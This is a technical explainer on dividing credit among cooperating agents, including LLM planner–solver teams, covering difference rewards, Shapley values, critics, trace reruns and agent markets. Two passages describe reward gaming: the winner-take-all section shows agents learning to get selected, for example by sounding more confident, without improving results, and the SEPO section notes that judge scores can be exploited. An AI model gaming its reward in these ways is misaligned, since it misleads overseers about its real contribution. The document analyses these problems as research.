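In backpropagation, the network itself is the model. In the two-layer example, the derivative of −12 is the rate at which the loss would have changed if *h* had been slightly larger. The engineer can calculate it without a second run because every later step of the calculation is known. Earlier methods lacked this knowledge. In the classifier systems that John Holland began to study in the 1970s, a rule that produced a good output passed reward back to the rules that had activated it, so useless rules could collect reward by activating useful ones.

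Policy gradient methods learn from rewards without predicting any alternative. A commenter on the post argued that one of them, REINFORCE, is therefore a counterexample, and Demski came to accept this as plausible, while noting that the method may depend on similar situations recurring. The argument therefore holds for dividing credit, but a team can learn without dividing it. For agents that exchange text, the counterfactual has to come from rerunning part of the system or predicting the result.

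### The difference reward

The simplest way to use a counterfactual is to subtract it. The difference reward of agent *i* is

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ, *c*ᵢ),

where *z* is the record of what all the agents did and *G* is the team's reward. In the second term, a fixed default *c*ᵢ, such as doing nothing, replaces agent *i*'s action. Wolpert and Tumer call this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never lived.

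The second term does not depend on what agent *i* did, so changing its action changes *D*ᵢ and *G* by the same amount, and the agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that the other agents cause. With a default of 0, each agent in the earlier *N*-bit example would receive its own bit as its reward. In simulated networks, the routing cost per packet was up to 32% higher with shortest-path routing than with agents that learned from approximate difference rewards, even though the shortest-path routers had better information about the loads.

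In a chain of agents, the second term is harder to define. Suppose an engineer deletes the planner's hint from a finished trace but leaves the solver's answer unchanged. The reward stays the same, so the planner's difference reward is always zero. To prevent this, Wolpert and Tumer's theorem requires replacing everything the action affected, including the solver's answer, with defaults. But then there is no answer to score, so the second term is zero and the planner's difference reward equals the shared reward. A more informative comparison would need a new run in which the solver works without a hint.

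The default can also be something other than the agent's absence. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that subtracting any term that does not depend on the agent's own action keeps its reward aligned with the team's. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* therefore compares an agent's action with its average action. By that measure, message A is worth 0.9 − 0.74 = 0.16 to the planner and message B is worth 0.5 − 0.74 = −0.24.

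### The Shapley value

When agents interact, their difference rewards need not add up to the team's result. Suppose a new team has a planner, a solver and a checker. The solver succeeds on 50% of tasks alone, 70% with the planner, 60% with the checker and 90% with both. The planner and checker never succeed without the solver. Removing the planner from the full team lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points, removing the checker lowers it by 20, and removing the solver lowers it by 90. These differences add up to 140 points, but the full team's success rate is 90%.

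The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides the 0.9 exactly. It imagines the team forming one member at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages over all possible orders:

| Order of joining | Planner adds | Solver adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, solver, checker | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Planner, checker, solver | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Solver, planner, checker | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
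| Solver, checker, planner | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Checker, planner, solver | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Checker, solver, planner | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.133** | **0.683** | **0.083** |

For *n* agents and a function *v* that gives the value of every subgroup, the formula is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)),

where *S* runs over all subgroups without agent *i*. This is the only rule that divides the whole value, treats interchangeable agents equally, gives nothing to an agent that never adds anything, and adds up when two tasks are combined into one.

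The two measures suit different decisions. An engineer deciding whether to keep the checker needs the 0.2 drop that removing it would cause, not the 0.083. For training, however, both measures are too coarse because they average an agent's contribution over many tasks. Training the planner requires knowing whether one particular hint was better than another.

### Why the rewards alone are not enough

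*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) analyses systems in which several agents produce outputs, a mechanism such as a router turns these into one final output, and only that output earns a reward. It begins with two systems that each have two agents. Each agent tosses a fair coin and outputs 0 or 1. The first system uses agent 1's bit as its final output, the second uses agent 2's, and the reward equals that bit. Both systems earn 1 half the time, so nobody could tell them apart by their rewards, even though agent 1 completely determines the reward in the first and has no influence on it in the second.

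Therefore, no formula that takes only the rewards as input can measure what each agent contributed. A trace that pairs each reward with the agents' outputs does distinguish the two systems, because the reward always matches agent 1's bit in one and is unrelated to it in the other. The score-function estimator relies on this pairing.

### Paying only the agent whose answer was used

Ben-Gal and Tong use the name winner-take-all for a rule that rewards only the agent whose answer the router chooses. In their two-agent example, for a given problem and pair of answers, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. Agent 1's contribution is the expected reward with both agents present minus the expected reward if the router always used agent 2's answer. The last column of the table shows the expected reward that agent 2 loses to agent 1.

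| Correct answers | Shared reward, on average | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 2 only | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

When both answers are correct, the system succeeds with or without agent 1, but winner-take-all still gives agent 1 an average reward of 0.8. When only agent 1 is correct, its reward equals its contribution. When only agent 2 is correct, agent 1 lowers the chance of success from 1 to 0.2, so its contribution is negative, but winner-take-all gives it a reward of 0. In every row, agent 1's reward equals its contribution plus the reward that agent 2 loses because agent 1 is present.

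This overpayment biases training only if an agent can change how much it takes. Suppose agent 1 learns to write more confidently, which raises its chance of selection from 0.8 to 0.9 without making it more accurate. When both answers are correct, its average pay rises from 0.8 to 0.9, while the system's reward stays at 1. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that winner-take-all follows the exact gradient of the agent's own expected pay, *U*ᵢ = E[1{*I* = *i*} *G*], where *I* is the selected agent. Since the system's expected reward is the sum of all these *U*ⱼ, the bias is

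−∇ᵢ Σ_{j≠i} *U*ⱼ,

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent *i*'s parameters. If the router ignores what the agents write, the bias is zero. Otherwise, training can favour being selected over helping the system, which Ben-Gal and Tong regard as an alignment problem that need not show up in the reward figures.

They also trained eight small simulated systems in which they could compute every gradient exactly. In all eight, winner-take-all training reached a lower final reward than shared-reward training. On average, it covered 85% of the distance from the initial reward to the best possible reward, compared with 99% for shared-reward training.

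### When one number per agent is enough

Agents interact when the amount one adds depends on which others are present. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that if any agents interact, it is impossible to give each agent a single number so that any subgroup's numbers add up to its value. In the example of the planner, solver and checker, the planner's number would have to be 0 and the solver's 0.5, because those are their values alone, but together they are worth 0.7.

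Shapley values don't escape this result. The planner's and solver's values add up to 0.817, not to the 0.7 that the pair achieves. They add up correctly only for the full team. To account for every subgroup, a contribution has to depend on which agents are already there:

Δ_{i|S} = *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*).

These are the entries in the table of joining orders. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that no other set of contributions adds up to the group's value in every order.

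The values still depend on how one models an agent's absence. *Removal* runs the rest of the system without the agent. *Retention* keeps the agent in place but replaces its actual output with an average over the outputs it might have produced. The two methods can give different values. Suppose agent 1 in the router example is correct 60% of the time and the selection probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Under retention, a correct answer from agent 1 contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32 whatever agent 2 answers. Under removal, it contributes 0 if agent 2 is also correct and 0.8 if agent 2 is wrong. Retention can also be used in a pipeline that would stop working without one of its agents.

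### The same average gradient with less noise

Ben-Gal and Tong treat a contribution as valid for training only if its baseline does not depend on the agent's own output. The baseline may depend on the outputs of agents that work in parallel, because these agents choose independently given the same input. When the agent is a planner, the baseline may not depend on the answer of a solver that has read the planner's hint, because that answer carries information about the hint. Every retention contribution meets this condition. Under removal, the comparison of the full system with the system minus one agent meets it, but comparisons between smaller groups may not.

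All valid signals therefore have the same expected gradient as the shared reward, so a better contribution signal can help only by reducing noise. A prediction of what the other agents would have achieved causes no bias, even if it is badly wrong, as long as it does not depend on the agent's own output.

For signals that consist of the reward minus a baseline, plus random error, the noise has three parts. Let *ψ*ᵢ be the derivative of the log-probability of agent *i*'s output, *X* the training signal, and *V* the total variance of a gradient estimate over all its components. Then

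*V*(*ψ*ᵢ*X*) = *V*(*ψ*ᵢ(*ḡ* − *B*_best)) + E[*ω̄*ᵢ(*β* − *B*_best)²] + E[*ω*ᵢ*ζ*²].

- The first term is a floor that no signal of this kind can remove. It comes from the variation in the agent's own output. Here *ḡ* is the expected reward once all the parallel agents have produced their outputs, and *B*_best is the best baseline that ignores agent *i*'s output.
- The middle term is the mismatch between *B*_best and the baseline *β* that the signal actually subtracts. The weight *ω*ᵢ is the squared length of *ψ*ᵢ, and *ω̄*ᵢ is its average given what the agent has read.
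- The last term comes from the error *ζ* that remains even when all the outputs are fixed. It includes the luck of the router's draw, the randomness of later agents and any error in estimating the contribution.

The router example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose each agent is correct half the time, the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 regardless of their answers, and a logistic parameter controls agent 1's chance of being correct. With these values, the true gradient is 0.2 and the floor is zero.

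| Signal for agent 1 | Baseline mismatch | Remaining error | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.085 |
| Shared reward minus its average of 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.020 | 0.0225 |
| Exact removal contribution | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Exact retention contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A more accurate measure of each agent's contribution is not necessarily a better training signal. The exact removal contribution is less noisy than the plain shared reward but noisier than the shared reward with a simple average subtracted. The extra noise arises because it subtracts agent 2's reward in full, although agent 2 determines the result only a fifth of the time.

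### Tests on school mathematics

Ben-Gal and Tong tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their agents were copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, each with a different prompt and its own small set of trainable weights. Before training, the agents solved 51% to 61% of the problems. For each problem, every agent wrote four answers, the router made four selections, and only the selected answers earned a reward.

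They first measured gradient noise with three agents, as the mean squared size of an update divided by its value under shared reward. The exact removal contribution scored 0.37, but computing it requires marking every answer. The practical estimate predicts the rewards of unselected answers and corrects the predictions with the observed rewards, which involves dividing by the selection probabilities. It scored 1.90 early in training and 15.4 after 150 updates, when the router had become confident and some of those probabilities were very small. A hybrid signal that avoids dividing by these probabilities scored 0.73, but when they applied GRPO's division by the standard deviation, its score rose to 1.92, making it noisier than shared reward. GRPO's division rescales every update, which cancels the benefit of smaller updates.

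Lower noise did not improve training with three agents. Over seven runs of 500 updates, average accuracy on 1,319 test problems rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.4 with the removal estimate and 3.3 with the hybrid. These differences could be due to chance, and all four predictions that Ben-Gal and Tong had recorded in advance failed. After the first five runs, the hybrid had appeared to beat the removal estimate (*p* = 0.007), but that lead disappeared after two more runs, in one of which an agent's performance collapsed.

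The next experiment used nine agents, where theory predicts a larger benefit. For one of the trained roles, the removal estimate's noise relative to that of shared reward was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. Each team had three untrained agents and three identical copies of each of two trained roles. Within each role, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the removal estimate. The router picked answers uniformly at random, which made winner-take-all unbiased and kept each agent's selection probability at one ninth, so the three signals differed only in noise. Ben-Gal and Tong trained 21 teams at five learning rates, which set the size of each update. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points. A copy counts as collapsed if it ended more than five points below the untrained agent.

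| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate | Collapsed copies, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0, 0 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0, 0 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4, 1 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6, 3 and 3 of 6 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6, 6 and 5 of 6 |

Ben-Gal and Tong chose the three lowest learning rates in advance for their main test. At those rates, the removal estimate beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (*p* = 0.000075). Its best learning rate was twice that of shared reward, which fits the theory of gradient steps, in which the largest step that still improves the system on average is inversely proportional to the mean squared size of the update. With each signal at its own best rate, the removal estimate gained 5.5 points more than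 shared reward, although the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20. It beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.071).

The random router isolates the effect of noise, but it also means these nine agents never interact. The experiment therefore does not show how much finer credit would help a planner and solver that depend on each other.

Shared reward is noisy but not wrong, so the reason to use finer credit is efficiency. Noise falls in proportion to the number of rollouts. The removal estimate has a relative noise of 0.09, so shared reward would need about 11 times as many rollouts to match it. The hybrid's relative noise is 0.73, so matching it would take about 1.4 times as many. Finer credit is worth computing when it takes less compute than those extra rollouts. In these experiments it required no additional answers from the agents, but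 a method that reruns the system for every agent could easily use more compute than it saves in a team of three.

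## How can each agent's contribution be estimated?

Ben-Gal and Tong tested their credit signals on a system in which a router picks one of several finished answers. The rejected answers still exist, so an engineer can score them or predict their scores. But in a chain of agents, if the planner sends hint A, no answer to hint B exists. Researchers have tried to supply the missing result by training a model to predict it, by rerunning the system with the other hint, by asking a language model to judge who deserves the credit, and by letting the agents pay one another.

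### Predicting the alternatives with a critic

Prediction is the natural choice when it is impossible to go back and try another move. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) trained teams of units in the war game StarCraft, which can't be returned to an exact earlier state. Their method, COMA, trains one critic for the whole team to estimate *Q*(*s*, *u*), the total reward to expect when the agents take the joint action *u* (the list of everyone's actions) in state *s*. The critic can use the full state of the game because it is needed only during training, and during play each agent relies on what it can see itself.

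The advantage of agent *a* is

*A*ᵃ(*s*, *u*) = *Q*(*s*, *u*) − Σ_{u′} *π*ᵃ(*u*′ | *h*ᵃ) *Q*(*s*, (*u*₋ₐ, *u*′)),

where *h*ᵃ is what the agent has seen and done so far. The sum runs over every action *u*′ the agent could have taken, weighted by its probability, while the other agents' actions *u*₋ₐ stay the same.

Suppose a unit attacks with probability 0.7 and retreats with probability 0.3. If its partner attacks, the critic predicts a reward of 10 for attacking and 4 for retreating. The average weighted by the unit's action probabilities is 8.2, so attacking has an advantage of 1.8. If the partner retreats, the predicted rewards are 2 for attacking and 5 for retreating. The weighted average is then 2.9, so the same attack has an advantage of −0.9.

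*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as the difference reward computed from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. It needs no default action because it compares the agent's action with the agent's own average behaviour. The subtracted sum leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as any valid baseline does. But the first term is also a prediction rather than the observed reward, so a poor critic can still bias training.

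COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each of the agent's own actions. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs, while a critic with one output for every joint action would need 100,000. The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over 35 training runs.

| Method | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons, 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
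| Critics that see only one agent's information | 56 | 58 | 57 | 19 |
| One critic for the team, ordinary baseline | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |
| Hand-written rule | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |

Giving the critic the whole team's information produced most of the improvement, adding 13 to 27 points. The counterfactual baseline added another 4 to 10, though the smallest of these gains is within the margin of error. With the mixed team, COMA did worse than a rule that makes the units run into range and attack one enemy at a time.

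COMA can sum over a StarCraft unit's actions because there are few of them, but a planner could write far too many different hints to list. An engineer could sample a few hints and have a critic score them, but the critic would then have to predict how a solver will respond to unfamiliar text.

### Splitting the team's value into individual values

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, argue that a fully centralised critic becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents. (Foerster and colleagues found that exploration, not the critic, limited the size of their teams.) Value decomposition gives each agent a network that assigns a number *Q*ₐ to each of its own actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. During training, a formula combines the numbers for the chosen actions into a prediction of the team's total reward. Value decomposition networks,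 or VDN, simply add them:

*Q*_tot = Σ *Q*ₐ.

QMIX uses a small neural network instead. In the notation of *Weighted QMIX* (2020), *Q*_tot = *f*ₛ(*Q*₁, …, *Q*ₙ), where the function *f*ₛ can change with the state *s* but must satisfy

∂*Q*_tot/∂*Q*ₐ ≥ 0 for every agent.

Raising one agent's number therefore never lowers the predicted total, so when every agent picks its own best action, the team takes the joint action with the highest predicted total.

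No gradient passes through the agents' discrete actions, but the prediction of the team's reward is differentiable end to end. Backpropagation can therefore divide the credit among the agents by carrying the prediction error through the mixing formula into each agent's network.

However, a sum of individual values cannot represent every team's rewards. Rashid and colleagues built a game in which agent 1 first chooses between two rounds. In the safe round, both agents always receive 7. In the risky round, they receive 8 if both play B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best approximation of 0, 1, 1 and 8 by a sum of individual values is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. VDN learned nearly these values. Its estimate for the best outcome was 6.51, which is less than 7, so it chose the safe round. QMIX learned the correct value of 8 and chose the risky round.

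QMIX succeeds here because B is the better action whatever the partner does. It fails when an agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Suppose two agents write parts of a program in parallel and succeed only if both use metres or both use feet. Neither unit is better on its own, so no ranking that ignores the other agent's choice is right. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to value decomposition for language models in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, because the effect of a message depends heavily on its context.

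In StarCraft II battles with three to nine units a side, QMIX matched or beat VDN on every map. On the two largest mixed teams, VDN did worse than a simple rule. But each agent's *Q*ₐ only ranks that agent's actions. As Rashid and colleagues point out, it does not estimate any expected reward, so comparing *Q*ₐ values between agents does not show which agent contributed more.

### Rerunning the system from a recorded message

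Teams that communicate in text can often do what a StarCraft team cannot, which is to go back. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, propose C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. To credit a planner's hint, C3 restores the trace up to the moment before the planner wrote it. The planner then writes *n* alternative hints from the same input, and the later agents finish the run *c*ⱼ times after hint *j*. The estimated value of the hint is the average reward of these continuations,

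*Q̂*ⱼ = (1/*c*ⱼ) Σₘ *R*ₘ.

Its baseline is the average reward of all the other hints, weighted by their numbers of continuations, and its advantage is the difference:

*b*₋ⱼ = Σ_{k≠j} *c*ₖ*Q̂*ₖ / Σ_{k≠j} *c*ₖ,  *Â*ⱼ = *Q̂*ⱼ − *b*₋ⱼ.

Suppose four hints each receive four continuations, of which 4, 3, 2 and 1 succeed. Each hint's value is its success rate, and its baseline is the average value of the other three hints. The best hint has a value of 1 and a baseline of 0.5, so its advantage is 0.5. The worst has a value of 0.25 and a baseline of 0.75, so its advantage is −0.5. GRPO includes each hint in its own baseline, which would make these advantages smaller.

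These estimates are correct on average if the trace contains everything that affects the rest of the run. Formally, for every message *a* that the engineer wants to evaluate,

P(later messages, *R* | *a*, trace so far) = P(later messages, *R* | *a*, complete state).

Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- *Recorded.* The trace holds every relevant variable, including tool results, memory and routing decisions, and the engineer restores them all. The estimate is unbiased.
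- *Resampled.* Something random, such as a noisy tool, produces a fresh result on each rerun, with the same probabilities as in the original run. The estimate stays unbiased but becomes noisier.
- *Hidden state.* Something outside the trace affects the result and the rerun does not reproduce it. There is no guarantee.

A planner and solver that exchange only text meet the condition easily. A coding agent that has edited files meets it only if the engineer also restores the files. An agent that has sent an email may have had effects outside the system that can't be undone using a log. Chen and colleagues advise assuming that a system has hidden state unless someone can show otherwise.

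### How noisy the reruns are

Let *σ*² be the variance of the reward after a given message. If all *n* alternatives have the same *σ*² and receive *c* continuations each, the variance of an estimated advantage is

*σ*²/*c* + *σ*²/((*n* − 1)*c*) = *σ*²*n*/(*c*(*n* − 1)).

The first term comes from the message's own continuations and the second from those in its baseline. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the variance is *σ*²/4 + *σ*²/12 = *σ*²/3. If a hint leads to success half the time, *σ*² is 0.25 and the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.29. That is still large compared with the gap of 0.4 between the success rates after messages A and B, even though estimating the credit for one agent's choice took 16 continuations. The formula also treats the four hints as fixed, so it leaves out the random variation in which hints the planner writes.

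For a fixed number of continuations, using fewer alternatives makes the estimate less noisy. With sixteen continuations, the variance is *σ*²/4 for two alternatives and 0.57*σ*² for eight. But two alternatives allow only one comparison. In tests, Chen and colleagues found noise between 0.90 and 1.07 times what the formula predicts.

In experiments, C3 works less well with more agents because the differences between the alternatives can shrink, even though the number of agents does not appear in the formula. Chen and colleagues gave the first agent in each of six teams four alternatives, with four continuations each. They split the continuations into halves and measured how well the two halves agreed on the ranking of the alternatives, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

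| Team | Variance of the messages' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 2 agents taking 4 turns | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

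In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, and one restatement is nearly as good as another, so the ranking is almost pure noise. If *S* is the variance of the true values and *N* is the noise variance, the expected agreement is *S*/(*S* + 2*N*). By this formula, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 100 continuations per alternative in each half, instead of two, to match the two-agent chain's agreement. The measurements cover only the opening message, so the contribution of a later agent whose work matters more might be easier to estimate.

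### Reruns compared with a critic

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a critic could replace the reruns. They trained a small language model to predict the value of a message from 400 recorded situations, each with four alternatives and four continuations. They compared its rankings in new situations with a reference built from 16 fresh continuations per alternative. The critic's rank correlation with the reference was 0.29, while C3 reached 0.69 with four continuations. The correlation between two independent references of 16 continuations was only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest score the test could measure.

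Using up to four times as many rollouts did not close the gap. The critic's 95% interval never extended above 0.45, while the lower end of C3's was 0.59. This comparison covers only one small critic on one two-agent system, and a larger model might predict better. The critic also needs no continuations once it is trained, whereas C3 needs 16 for every group of four messages.

The training experiments used two copies of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. One copy, the Reasoner, writes a plan, and the other, the Actor, solves the problem. C3 sampled two plans per problem and four answers per plan, which takes 10 messages, compared with 16 for eight separate runs. The comparison methods were MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic reads all the agents' inputs, and MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same group-normalised score. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five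 training runs.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

C3's lead of 8.3 points over MAGRPO on MATH500, a set of competition problems, is far outside the margin of error. The other three differences between these methods are not statistically significant.

The MATH500 gain also depends on a limit of 512 tokens per message. When Chen and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens, the untrained model scored 88.5% and C3 raised this to 89.5%. Part of the large gain under the 512-token limit may therefore come from learning to finish within it. With the longer limit, C3 averaged 65.3% over four benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for MAPPO and 63.0% for the untrained model, but each method was trained only once. MAGRPO collapsed late in its run and ended at 1.9% on MATH500,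 although an earlier version of the same model had scored 89.0%.

C3 more clearly reduces compute. It used 120 million training tokens in the longer setting, 37% fewer than MAPPO, because it reruns only what comes after the message being evaluated. With a third agent that checks the answer, it used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO.

### Why deleting an agent measures something else

A simpler counterfactual, called agent ablation, is to remove the agent and measure the result. Suppose the solver succeeds on 60% of problems without a hint. Compared with no hint, message A is worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and message B is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Compared with the planner's average success, they are worth 0.16 and −0.24, as before. Both methods put A ahead of B by 0.4, but ablation gives each message 0.14 more credit because it includes the planner's average improvement over no hint.

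More rollouts will not remove this offset, because deleting a message measures a different quantity. Deletion also gives the later agents an unusual prompt, with a gap where they would normally find a message. The offset does no harm when an engineer compares two hints for the same problem, but it can mislead in comparisons between the planner and another agent, because each agent has its own offset.

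Chen and colleagues deleted the first agent's message in 150 runs of a three-agent team. The measured offset averaged about 0.16 in absolute value on a reward scale from 0 to 1, though some of this is sampling noise. In the runs where the message mattered most, positive and negative offsets nearly cancelled, so their average was only 0.02.

Deletion can still give an unbiased training signal, because the offset shifts the estimated advantage but not the average gradient.

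### A cheaper counterfactual

Li and colleagues use deletion for training in a method called counterfactual credit policy optimization, or CCPO. For each run of a Thinker and a Solver, which correspond to the planner and solver here, the solver also answers the problem alone. The planner's credit is

Δ = *R*_joint − *R*_solo.

This method requires one extra answer per run and doesn't require restoring a trace. Removing the solver would leave no answer to grade, so the solver learns from a mixture of its joint and solo rewards. The joint reward gets more weight if the planner has helped in earlier runs.

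CCPO then normalises the credits within each group of runs on the same problem, which weakens the case for subtracting the solo result. The solver's solo answer does not depend on the hint, so subtracting its result does not help identify the best of four hints. Suppose all four joint runs succeed, and the solo attempts paired with them succeed, succeed, fail and succeed. The credits are 0, 0, 1 and 0. Normalising them gives advantages of −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 and −0.58, so training favours the third hint only because the solo attempt paired with it failed. GRPO with a shared reward would make no update in this case. Such errors average out over many problems, but they add noise to the planner's training.

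The results are mixed. With GRPO, CCPO beat shared reward on MATH500 for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, it scored 1.4 points higher than shared reward for one model and 2.6 lower for another. On AMC23, a much smaller set of competition problems, CCPO with GRPO ranged from 15 points above shared reward to 12.5 below. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used more compute than shared reward, so Li and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences.

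### Asking a language model to divide the credit

A person who reads a trace can often see, for example, that the planner's hint was wrong and the solver ignored it. Two methods from 2025 use a language model to make this kind of judgement. In LLM-MCA, by Nagpal and colleagues, the model reads the agents' interaction and divides the credit among them. In QLLM, by Jiang and colleagues, the model writes a function that computes the credit, and this function replaces the mixing network in QMIX. An engineer can read the function and test it on cases with a known answer. A model that judges each trace directly provides no such function to inspect, and its scores may change with the wording of the trace.

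A judge's score, unlike a baseline, depends on what the agent wrote. If the judge gives confident explanations higher scores, training will produce confident explanations whether or not they help.

One safeguard is to limit how far the judge can move the reward. Li and colleagues do this in SEPO, a method in which the planner and solver score themselves and each other. A separate program checks the final answer and sets the reward to +1 or −1. The scores determine each agent's share *w*ᵢ of the credit, and subtracting that agent's average share over runs on the same problem gives a bonus. The reward is

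*r*ᵢ = 1 + 0.2 × bonusᵢ after a success, and *r*ᵢ = −1 − 0.2 × bonusᵢ after a failure.

An agent that claims a large share gains if the run succeeds and loses if it fails. The bonus lies between −1 and 1, so the reward is at most −0.8 for a failed run and at least 0.8 for a successful one.

This limit stops working if GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all four runs succeed and the planner's rewards are 1.03, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.97. The standard deviation is 0.022, so the advantages become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. On problems that the team always solves, the agents' evaluations of one another alone determine the update, and small differences in those evaluations have as much effect as the difference between success and failure would on other problems.

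In single runs with GSPO, SEPO scored 0 to 1.4 points higher than shared reward on MATH500, and between 7.5 points lower and 10 points higher on AMC23. Li and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee for SEPO and warn that the scores can be noisy or exploitable.

Rerunning the system checks the judge more directly. An engineer can take a sample of messages, measure each one's value with many continuations, and see whether the judge ranks them in the same order. The measured values must come from fresh runs, because comparing the judge with its own earlier scores tests only its consistency. Chen and colleagues tested their critic this way but did not include a language-model judge. If the system can't be rerun, the remaining test is whether the trained team improves, which does not show whether the credit was right.

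### Letting agents pay one another

A market lets each agent earn credit without anyone dividing the final reward. In John Holland's bucket brigade (1985), rules bid for the chance to post messages on a shared board. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces how later researchers tightened the scheme. Jürgen Schmidhuber let agents set their own bids and required that payments neither create nor destroy credit. Eric Baum's Hayek machine (1999) strictly enforces property rights. At each step, the highest bidder buys the right to act from the previous owner, acts, collects any reward and then sells the right to the next agent.

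Suppose the planner pays 0.6 for the right to write a message to the solver. A solver that knows its own success rates will pay up to 0.9 for the right to act after message A and up to 0.5 after message B. If it bids these amounts, the planner gains 0.3 with A and loses 0.1 with B. The 0.4 difference in price is the factor that backpropagation could not supply. A solver that pays 0.9 after message B loses 0.4 per run on average, so it eventually runs out of money and stops winning auctions.

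The scheme needs no replay or central critic, but it still relies on prediction. The solver's bid is a forecast of its reward, and the planner's credit is only as accurate as that forecast. The market replaces one critic for the whole team with many small ones, each of which loses wealth when its forecast is wrong.

Chang and colleagues proved in 2020 that a version with Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, has an equilibrium that produces the best overall policy. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. The proof does not show that agents that learn by trial and error will reach it.

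Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend the idea from one right to act to many goods, so that several agents can work on different parts of a task at once. If an agent's work is differentiable and the prices of its outputs are stable, it can calculate what to pay for its inputs with the chain rule:

gradient of its bid = (derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs) × (output prices).

Prices then flow backwards through the market, as derivatives do through a network. These derivatives do not exist for agents that write text, so the agents would have to learn their bids from experience.

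They also suggest a market of language models, each of which adds a step of reasoning to a shared message and sells the result. An agent could pay to read only part of the message, so that its payment would depend on the parts it used. But the agent would have to see the text before buying it to judge its value, and could then keep it without paying. To prevent this, a second model could read the text, place the bid and then have its memory deleted.

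Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report no experiments with these designs. They call for proofs that such markets converge, and expect a search through many simple agents to be less efficient than following a gradient. The search would also require storing far more agents than the final system uses. Markets have a clear rule for paying agents, but nobody has shown that training a team of language models with this rule works better than training it with a shared reward.

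### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in where errors enter and what an engineer has to pay to reduce them.

| Method | Bias | Noise | Extra compute | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic (COMA) | Yes, when the critic predicts badly | Low | Training the critic | No |
| Value decomposition (VDN, QMIX) | Yes, when the team does not fit the formula | Low | Training the value networks | No |
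| Reruns (C3) | None if the trace is complete | *σ*²/3 with four alternatives and four continuations each | *n* × *c* partial runs per decision | Yes, from the credited message |
| Deletion (CCPO) | An offset in the credit, none in the gradient before rescaling | That of two separate runs | One solo answer per run | Only a fresh run without the agent |
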